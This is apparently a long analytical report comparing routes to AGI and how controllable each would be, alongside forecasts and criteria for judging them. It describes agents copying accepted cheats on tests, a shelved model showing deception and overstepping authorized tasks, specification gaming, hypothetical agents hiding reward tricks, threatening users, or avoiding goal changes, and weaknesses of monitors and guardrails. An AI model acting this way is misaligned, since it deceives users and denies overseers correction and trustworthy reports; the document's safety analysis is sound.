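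Catching the cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat works as permission, much as people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The cheat also shows the agent how to pass a test that legitimate code can't pass, which would explain why agents copied rejected cheats too.

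In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds after one agent began cheating. However, when the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. These results matter for the LLM-first route because its developers increasingly rely on large groups of agents that share their work, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Some of the results are encouraging. In one experiment, a plain-English warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But when the record already showed an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so a model can learn from human text without picking up this habit. Vaid notes, however, that other researchers found that an earlier model,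 Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' reward hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one good result doesn't show that a company has solved the problem.

### Safety training, and the cost of failing a safety test

Anthropic has found that some alignment training carries over to very different situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but didn't improve results on separate audits.

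By December, the company sounded less confident. Jack Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, which had also found one kind of training that didn't carry over. But it makes good test results harder to trust, because nobody can safely test the case that matters most, in which a model could really escape human control.

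In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. The tests caught these problems before release, but it is worrying that a company with so much experience still trained a leading model that failed them.

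These failures have also delayed LLM-first developers, though not by much so far. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Delays this short won't let Oak Lab or Ineffable Intelligence catch up, but those labs might if making each new model safe took a year.

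### Can users correct an agent's reward?

RL-first developers can't count on human text to teach their agents to behave well. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents learning from experience would increase some risks. An agent that works toward a goal for months gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that doesn't think in human terms would be harder to interpret.

Silver and Sutton also expect some safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it was upsetting people and change its behavior. Users could correct a bad reward before it did much harm. In a well-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns the whole Earth into them. Silver and Sutton expect signs of human concern to change the machine's reward long before that. They compare this to how people adjust one another's goals after noticing that someone is gaming those goals,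 and say neither process guarantees perfect alignment.

Finally, they think slow feedback from the real world may slow AI that improves itself, since even an AI-designed drug needs lengthy trials. That is true of drugs, but an agent can practice breaking into computers as fast as the computers run. Ineffable also plans to train its agents in a constructed world, where they wouldn't have to wait for real events. Slow feedback would limit an agent like Oak Lab's more, if it learned in the physical world.

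Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will learn mainly from experience, but does not agree that adjustable rewards will make it safe. Suppose an agent's reward depends on the user's step count. Attaching the step counter to a paint shaker would earn more reward than persuading the user to go for a walk. If the reward also includes the user's reported satisfaction, the agent could earn more by threatening the user into reporting that they are satisfied.

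Byrnes imagines a reward made of 100 signals, with the user's feedback setting their weights, and calls the result a "100-dimensional snake pit". Choosing the weights better doesn't help if every combination leads a sufficiently capable agent to do something dangerous. The agent still needs a reward that is safe to maximize, and Byrnes says nobody has found one.

This is an old problem in reinforcement learning. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a student copying someone else's homework to get a good grade. In one famous case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to go in circles because this scored more points than finishing the race. Developers fix such problems by changing the reward or the game and retraining the agent.

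Byrnes expects that users can keep fixing bad rewards as they notice them until agents can foresee the correction. Suppose the fitness agent earns 10 points a day for honest coaching and 100 for using the paint shaker. It gains 630 extra points if the user notices and fixes the reward after a week, but 32,850 if it can hide the trick for a year, so it has a strong reason to deceive the user.

Byrnes gives many examples of rewards that would go wrong but doesn't prove that every possible reward would. One commenter suggests that developers may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable AI, so they would have useful safety tools by then. Byrnes replies that developers will fix flagrant lying and cheating as they fix other bugs, but his main worry is agents capable enough to hide what they are doing. Silver has said that he doesn't claim to have the answers and that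 making such systems safe needs an enormous amount of research, so he and Byrnes disagree more about how promising this approach is than about whether the problem is solved.

### Following the reward too closely, or not closely enough

Further training usually makes an RL agent's value function a more accurate estimate of future reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that this creates a dilemma, because an agent whose estimate matches the reward very closely will also exploit mistakes in the reward.

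Suppose breaking a rule earns 10 points if nobody notices and costs 20 if someone does. If reviewers catch one case in ten, breaking the rule earns an average of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points,

so training makes it more common. If the reviewers caught more than a third of the cases, the average would be negative. But the agent could still learn to break rules wherever they rarely looked. A reward that depends only on what reviewers can see doesn't distinguish between following the rules and not getting caught.

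Developers could instead stop training the agent's goals before they match the reward too closely. Byrnes once proposed finding the concept of human flourishing inside an agent, making it a very strong goal, and preventing later training from weakening it. He has since become more pessimistic. What the agent pursued would depend on what it happened to experience before its goals were fixed, and on how it applied those goals to unfamiliar choices. If it later invented a drug that made people permanently content, its developers might not know whether it would count giving everyone the drug as flourishing.

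A capable agent might also avoid experiences that would change its goals, as a person might never try cigarettes for fear of getting addicted. This would help preserve good goals, but it would also keep developers from correcting bad ones.

Byrnes thinks human compassion suggests a solution. He describes being offered a bubble tea for destroying a distant planet full of happy aliens, with no chance that anyone would find out. Most people would refuse because the thought of the suffering is unpleasant. He suggests that the brain learns compassion mainly around other people and doesn't unlearn it when they are absent. He guesses that the equivalent rules for an AI's reward would take only dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows how to write them.

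### Moonshots: less warning, and guardrails built in

Brain-like AGI would pose the same dilemma, and developers would have much less warning if it advanced as quickly as Byrnes expects. Even after years of work on language models, they still get surprises like GPT-6.1 Astra. A brain-like AGI would also keep changing after its safety tests. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes doubts that trusted but weaker AIs could supervise it by checking a small sample of its decisions. If it had spent six months building a company, a supervisor would need much of the same background to judge a single decision.

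Other moonshots would pose different control problems. Chollet's approach might produce a readable program, although a very long one would be hard to follow. An emulation of a human brain would probably have human motives, which can be harmful. Outsiders can't assess the control problem at Safe Superintelligence or Core Automation because they don't know what the companies are building.

Yann LeCun wants to build safety into the way a machine plans. In the 2022 paper that introduced the JEPA, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, some of the machine's basic goals are fixed costs that training can't change. LeCun later described systems that would choose the plan with the lowest total of

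task cost + guardrail cost.

A kitchen robot might have a task penalty for unchopped vegetables and a huge guardrail penalty for moving a knife quickly near a person. Unlike with a language model, engineers could inspect the guardrail and change it without retraining the whole system.

The guardrail can only block harms that the robot predicts, though. V-JEPA 2's planner tried 8,000 sets of actions before each move. If half of them were dangerous and the world model mistook one in 1,000 of those for safe, four dangerous plans would get past the guardrail, and the planner would choose one if it was also predicted to finish the task sooner. Engineers would also have to write guardrails for harms much harder to define than a cut finger. Byrnes made much the same objection to LeCun's plan before he made it to Silver and Sutton's.

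### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions. The system would try to explain why people write what they do, rather than imitate them.

It would also give probabilities that take several theories into account. Suppose it wants to know whether an action proposed by another AI would cause serious harm. One theory, with a probability of 90%, puts the risk at 0.1%. The other, with a probability of 10%, puts it at 20%. The overall risk is

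0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.1%.

A guardrail that blocked any action with more than a 1% chance of harm would stop this one, but a system that trusted only the likelier theory would allow it. An LLM-first or RL-first developer could use a Scientist AI to check an agent, if the Scientist AI understood the world well enough to recognize what the agent was really planning.

A Scientist AI's weakness is that someone could easily turn it into an agent. A program could repeatedly query it for the action most likely to make a company rich and carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues recognize this danger, and competition would tempt companies to do this. A Scientist AI also wouldn't count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which requires an autonomous system, so a company racing to build AGI would have to be willing to stop short of that goal.

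### As language models get more reinforcement learning

Today's language models already combine imitation with learning from reward, so their safety depends partly on which has more influence. Byrnes illustrates this with a partly made-up example in *Foom & Doom 2*. A model's chance of writing a difficult proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on feedback, and 30% after RL with verifiable rewards. Pretraining accounts for 47 tenfold increases in that chance, and all later training accounts for about two and a half. That means about 95% of the improvement came from imitating people, although Byrnes puts it at 99%.

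The example helps explain why spending as much computation on RL as on pretraining doesn't make a model half RL agent. Byrnes also thinks RL uses most of its computation to generate attempts and relatively little to change the weights. But he expects the risk to grow with the amount of RL. Training on human feedback rewards a model that is reliably kind and one that is kind only until it can gain by betrayal equally, because both give the same answers. Training on checkable tasks then favors whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating that the checker misses. Vaid cites earlier research in which reward hacking learned in training spread to unrelated tasks.

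Byrnes suggests thinking of this as an exchange rate between competence and trustworthiness, and wonders whether developers can make a model more competent without making it any less trustworthy. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the answer depends heavily on how they train it. OpenAI had to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, while Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rules in Vaid's experiments. Neither result shows what would happen if a model far exceeded human ability and had fewer examples in human text to imitate.

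RL-first developers could move in the opposite direction. If Oak Lab pretrained an agent on human text, the agent might start with some of a language model's good habits, then gradually lose them over years of learning from reward. A language model that learned continually would face a similar risk. In both cases, developers would have to keep testing the system after release, since its weights would have changed since it passed the first test.

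Brain-like AGI looks hardest to control, because it would learn its behavior from reward and might become powerful before anyone had studied a weaker version. Ineffable's superlearner looks nearly as hard to control, since it would also learn without human examples, but a well-funded company training it in a constructed world would have more chances to test it along the way. Language models are still the easiest to control, and their developers could keep some of that advantage by keeping the models' reasoning readable and limiting how much the weights change between tests. Both measures would slow the developers down and make the models somewhat less capable, so a company that feared losing the race might not adopt them.

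## How to judge which route is most promising

The "most promising" route can mean the one that will probably reach AGI first, the one where another researcher or dollar would help most, or the one most likely to produce a system that people can control. An investor, a research funder and a regulator could therefore agree on all the evidence and each favor a different route. Even if language models turn out to be both the most likely way to reach AGI and the easiest to control, a donor with a million dollars might still do more good by funding something else.

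### Working on a theory before believing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that scientists should accept a theory if it has solved more problems than its rivals, but that a theory is worth pursuing if it is solving problems faster, even if it has solved fewer so far. Galileo's physics at first explained much less than Aristotle's, but it soon explained several things that Aristotle's couldn't, so it was worth working on before there was enough reason to believe it.

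Today the LLM-first route can do the most and is improving fastest. But it has far more researchers and money than the other routes, which partly explains its speed. A funder deciding where to add one more researcher should ask how much progress each route makes per researcher, which nobody has measured. The field can also divide its effort, so even if most researchers should work on language models, it doesn't follow that all of them should.

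Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, looked at how scientists repair a theory when evidence contradicts it. He called a research program progressive if the repairs lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. Newton's physics was progressive. Edmond Halley used it to predict when a comet would return, and the comet came back in 1758.

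Critics of language models often describe reasoning training, tools and memory as patches. By Lakatos's standard they have been good ones, because they led to abilities earlier models lacked, such as proving open conjectures. The language-model program would look more like a degenerating one if developers had to build new training environments for every job. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating program can recover. Neural networks were out of fashion for much of the 1990s, and a funder who had abandoned them for good would have missed the start of deep learning.

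### Seven criteria and how people can game them

A route is easier to bet on when its returns to scale are steady, because its builders can calculate how much the next tenfold increase in computation should improve performance. Genewein and colleagues note that scaling is the only one of their four pathways to superintelligence that has past data for fitting forecasts. The best check is to fit a curve to the results of small training runs and publish a prediction for a large run before starting it.

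A developer can make the same progress look smooth or sudden by choosing how to measure it. If an answer is ten tokens long and a model's accuracy on each token rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 0.1% to 3% to 35%. Sarma and colleagues cite research that found this kind of effect behind some apparent leaps in ability.

The number of unproved steps depends on who writes the list. "Continual learning" could be one step or ten, and a route's supporters have a reason to keep its list short. A fairer count would divide each route into separately testable steps and let critics add what supporters left out.

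To measure breadth, testers need tasks that developers haven't trained their systems on. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. They suggest adding new questions every month, generating questions during the test, and strictly limiting access to hidden test sets. A company can also broaden a system's skills by training it on one kind of task after another, so testers should give more weight to skills it wasn't trained for.

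An agent's measured sample efficiency depends on whether its earlier training is counted. DeepMind's AdA adapted to new tasks about as quickly as people did, but only after the equivalent of 420 years of practice. Leaving out that practice would make AdA look as efficient as a person. Quick adaptation is mostly what matters to an employer who wants to put a finished agent in a new job, but a small laboratory that has to train the agent needs to know how much practice it took.

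A route that will probably fail can still be worth trying if there is a cheap, decisive test of it, because a clear failure frees the money and researchers for something else. The route's supporters can avoid such a test indefinitely by saying that every failed system was too small. They should say in advance how large a system they would need to see fail before giving up.

Predictions made in advance are harder to adjust afterwards. A common way to score them is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave 30%. AI solved one in 2026, so the first group scores 0.19² ≈ 0.04 and the second scores 0.7² = 0.49. One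 event isn't enough to tell who forecasts well, though. People who make many vague predictions can later remember only the hits.

Useful results on the way to AGI fund more research and show that a method works outside the laboratory, but users may misjudge how useful those results are. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but programmers' impressions are still weak evidence of how much the tools help.

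A route can also be extremely useful without leading to AGI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, even if the best models stopped improving.

| Criterion | LLM-first | RL-first | Moonshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady returns to scale | Predictable in pretraining, less so in RL | Excellent in games with exact rules, unknown for ordinary work | JEPA robots follow a scaling law but are near its limit; most others have nothing to measure |
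| Unproved steps | Few but hard, mainly learning on the job and judgment on work no program can check | Many, including finding first rewards, a rich enough world and useful abstractions | One enormous step for brain-like AGI, several for the others |
| Breadth of ability | By far the widest | Games and simulated worlds | Puzzles, simple robot tasks and some fly behavior |
| Sample efficiency | Poor in pretraining, good at small unfamiliar games | Poor from scratch, then close to human in a simulated world | Good for program search on puzzles, unproved elsewhere |
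| Cost of a decisive test | High, because the remaining doubts concern months of real work | High for a complete agent, low for some of its parts | Fairly low for a worm emulation, unknown for secret projects |
| Advance predictions | Good for pretraining loss, mixed for dates | Sutton was right to bet on computation, but language models have benefited most | Few that anyone can check yet |
| Useful results so far | Proofs, software and large revenues | Game programs and training methods that language models now use | Robot planning and maps of small brains |

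Counting the rows in which each route does best would exaggerate the LLM-first lead, because breadth and useful results partly reflect how much money companies have spent. The unproved steps and the returns to scale seem most important for guessing which route will reach AGI first, and the LLM-first route does best on both. Its biggest weakness is that one of its few remaining steps, learning on the job, may be very hard.

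It is less clear where to spend the next dollar. Data centers spend about $430 billion a year on Nvidia's products. Another $1 billion would increase that by less than a quarter of 1%, but it would roughly double AMI Labs' funding. Money can't make up for a missing idea, though, so a cheap experiment on a specific question may be a better use of it than a larger budget for a whole laboratory.

None of these criteria measures how easy a system would be to control. High sample efficiency could make control harder by letting a small team build an AGI with little warning, as Byrnes fears. A funder who cares most about safety might therefore reject a moonshot because of its potential sample efficiency, even if that excites another funder.

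### What five steps at 80% add up to

All the probabilities in this example are invented. If a route needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the chance that all five work seems to be

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%.

This is correct only if success at one step tells us nothing about the others. Often it does, because the steps depend on the same basic idea. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the idea is right, in which case every step works. If it is wrong, each step still has a 60% chance of working. Each step then has the same 80% chance as before, but the chance that all five work is

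0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 54%.

Success at the first step also raises the chance of success at the next from 80% to 85%, because it is evidence that the basic idea is right.

Developers may also have backups for some steps. If every step has one that works half the time when the main plan fails, each step's chance of success rises to 90% and the route's rises to 59%. Continual learning, for example, might have several backups, since developers can try better notes, frequent retraining or small sets of added weights.

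The calculation can also be too optimistic. A sixth step that nobody thought of, with a 50% chance of working, would cut the original 33% to about 16%. Moonshots are especially prone to this error because nobody has pursued them far enough to know all the steps. Anyone who multiplies probabilities should say what links the steps, which ones have substitutes, and how likely the list is to be incomplete.

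### When routes fail together, and when one helps another

The chance that at least one route succeeds depends on how their failures are related. Suppose the LLM-first route has a 50% chance of reaching AGI by some date, the RL-first route 20%, and moonshots together 10%.

| How the routes are related | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| The other two can succeed only if LLM-first does | 50% |
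| An LLM-first failure frightens investors and cuts the others' chances to 10% and 5% | 57% |
| The routes succeed or fail independently | 64% |
| An LLM-first failure sends researchers to the others and raises their chances to 30% and 20% | 72% |
| No more than one route can succeed | 80% |

The routes could easily fail together. A financial crash or a long shortage of chips would hurt all of them, and they might share a technical obstacle, such as the difficulty of building a system that can learn for years without forgetting. But a problem with human data would hurt the LLM-first route most and barely affect Ineffable Intelligence's plan.

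Genewein and colleagues suggest that researchers may work harder on new paradigms if scaling reaches a limit, as in the 72% case. A crash caused by disappointment with language models could instead lead to the 57% case.

These relations also affect where the next dollar is most valuable. If the routes are independent, raising the moonshots' chance of success by one percentage point raises the overall chance of AGI by 0.4 points, because it helps only when both other routes fail. An extra point for the LLM-first route raises it by 0.72 points. The next dollar is better spent on moonshots if it would raise their chance by more than 1.8 times as much as it would raise the LLM-first route's. This assumes that AGI from any route would be equally welcome, which is doubtful if some would be much harder to control.

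A success on one route can also speed up another. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes the pathways from AGI to superintelligence as compounding, and Genewein and colleagues say that these pathways don't block one another and that progress on one may boost the rest. Those claims are about what happens after AGI, but the routes to AGI already help one another. Language models write simulations for robots, and reinforcement learning makes language models better at mathematics. The routes still compete for researchers and chips, so one route can hold the others back financially even when its technical progress helps them.

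The theory of AIXI gives a theoretical reason to expect the LLM-first and RL-first routes to meet. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, predicts what its environment will do and uses those predictions to choose actions. Genewein and colleagues cite work suggesting that most of the difficulty in building such an agent could lie in prediction, and that pretraining a huge model on varied data is a rough, practical version of AIXI's predictor. On this view, language models provide much of the predictor, and reinforcement learning and search then help developers add the planner. Genewein and colleagues warn that the arguments are incomplete, so this is only a modest point in favor of a hybrid.

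### What researchers think about scaling

People who doubt the LLM-first route often cite a survey published by AAAI (2025), a society of AI researchers. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought that scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Van der Weij notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. According to The Decoder, more than 60% favored a system with a large symbolic component, which is closer to Chollet's approach than to Sutton's or LeCun's.

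AAAI published the survey in March 2025, before most of the growth in RL for language models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It is also weaker evidence against the LLM-first route than it seems, because someone who expects AGI from a language model with better memory and continual learning could still say that scaling alone won't work. According to the accompanying report, AI systems struggled with long-term planning and couldn't learn continuously. Language models have since become much better at long tasks, but they still have trouble learning on the job.

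Asked to choose, 77% of the respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly, so many of them might want research money to go somewhere other than the fastest route to AGI.

The most recent large survey that Sarma and colleagues could cite in early 2026 was from 2023. Its median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. The median moved 13 years in one year, so it isn't a precise guide. Sarma and colleagues also mention that people tend to predict AGI is 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. The 2047 forecast fits that pattern, but the 2060 one doesn't.

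The central disagreement, which Sarma and colleagues call the capability crux, is whether existing deep learning designs will be enough for AGI, given more computation, more data and gradual improvements. They think the best evidence will come from training runs that cost at least $10 billion. Both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising, so researchers should look instead for progress on unfamiliar reasoning problems, questions of cause and effect, and long tasks with many steps.

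The price now looks like the wrong part of that test. A $10 billion run would cost at least 70 times as much as the runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, and models could develop the listed abilities without anyone ever paying that much. The recent proofs and ARC-AGI-3 scores support the view that existing designs will be enough, but neither shows whether a model can spend six months learning an unfamiliar job.

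Sarma and colleagues also associate each position with a date. People who expect scaling to be enough put AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who expect to need targeted new ideas put it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits put it in the 2050s or later. Alexander's Lindy calculation shows that the link between needing a new idea and waiting decades is weak. LeCun, who wants a different design, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer.

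### Forecasts of AGI, and who makes them

Shane Legg has given 2028 as his median date for AGI for decades, according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 he still put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, and he said GPT-6 Astra didn't meet even OpenAI's definition of AGI (凤凰网, *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, 2026). In November he provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65% (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

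Legg deserves credit for choosing a date for AGI early and mostly keeping to it. But he chose it before the transformer existed, so he can't have been predicting then that language models would reach AGI first.

In May 2026, Demis Hassabis expected AGI in four years or sooner. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) links this to growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical course. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) reports that by October he expected it in 2028 or 2029, although several technical problems remained. Since he splits Google DeepMind's work between scaling and innovation, his forecast supports a language model with important additions more than scaling alone.

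The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the *AI 2027* scenario in 2025, in which companies improve current systems until AI automates AI research. In December 2026 the group estimated that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts like this because they show what a decision would change. The forecast depends on the group's model of how AI research speeds up, which nobody can yet check against a completed example.

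| Forecaster | Forecast | Stake | Does it name a route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance of minimal AGI before 2028 | Helps lead Google DeepMind | No |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Runs Google DeepMind | Only indirectly, through his confidence in the industry's course |
| AI Futures Project, December 2026 | A six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days | Known for warning about fast progress | Yes, LLM-first with automated research |
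| LeCun, 2024 | Several years to a decade, possibly much longer | Worked at Meta and now leads a rival approach | Yes, world models |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median of 2047 | Careers and funding in many kinds of AI | No |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | Around 2033, with a fairly low bar for AGI | Mainly reputation for accuracy | No |

The median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many people, was about 2070 as recently as 2020, so it has moved even further than the surveys. Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecasting site has to define AGI by something checkable, which usually makes the target easier and the date earlier.

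Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, even though they benefit when investors and recruits think AGI is near. AI experts expected too little progress, and superforecasters and the public were further off. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had expected a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the top score was nearly three times that by September.

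This record is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, but much weaker evidence about which route is best. Most of the forecasts concerned benchmarks and revenue, which companies can influence directly, and they involved systems that already existed. Company leaders may also know about unreleased models. These advantages don't help them predict whether someone will discover the cortex's learning algorithm next year.

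Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the first draft of Sarma and colleagues' review. Human researchers directed, checked and revised the models' work, and the review treats skeptics of language models fairly.

Forecasts would be more useful for choosing between routes if forecasters gave a separate probability for each. They could estimate, for example, the chance that an agent trained without human data will do a month of ordinary office work by 2030, and how that chance would change if language models stopped improving in 2027.
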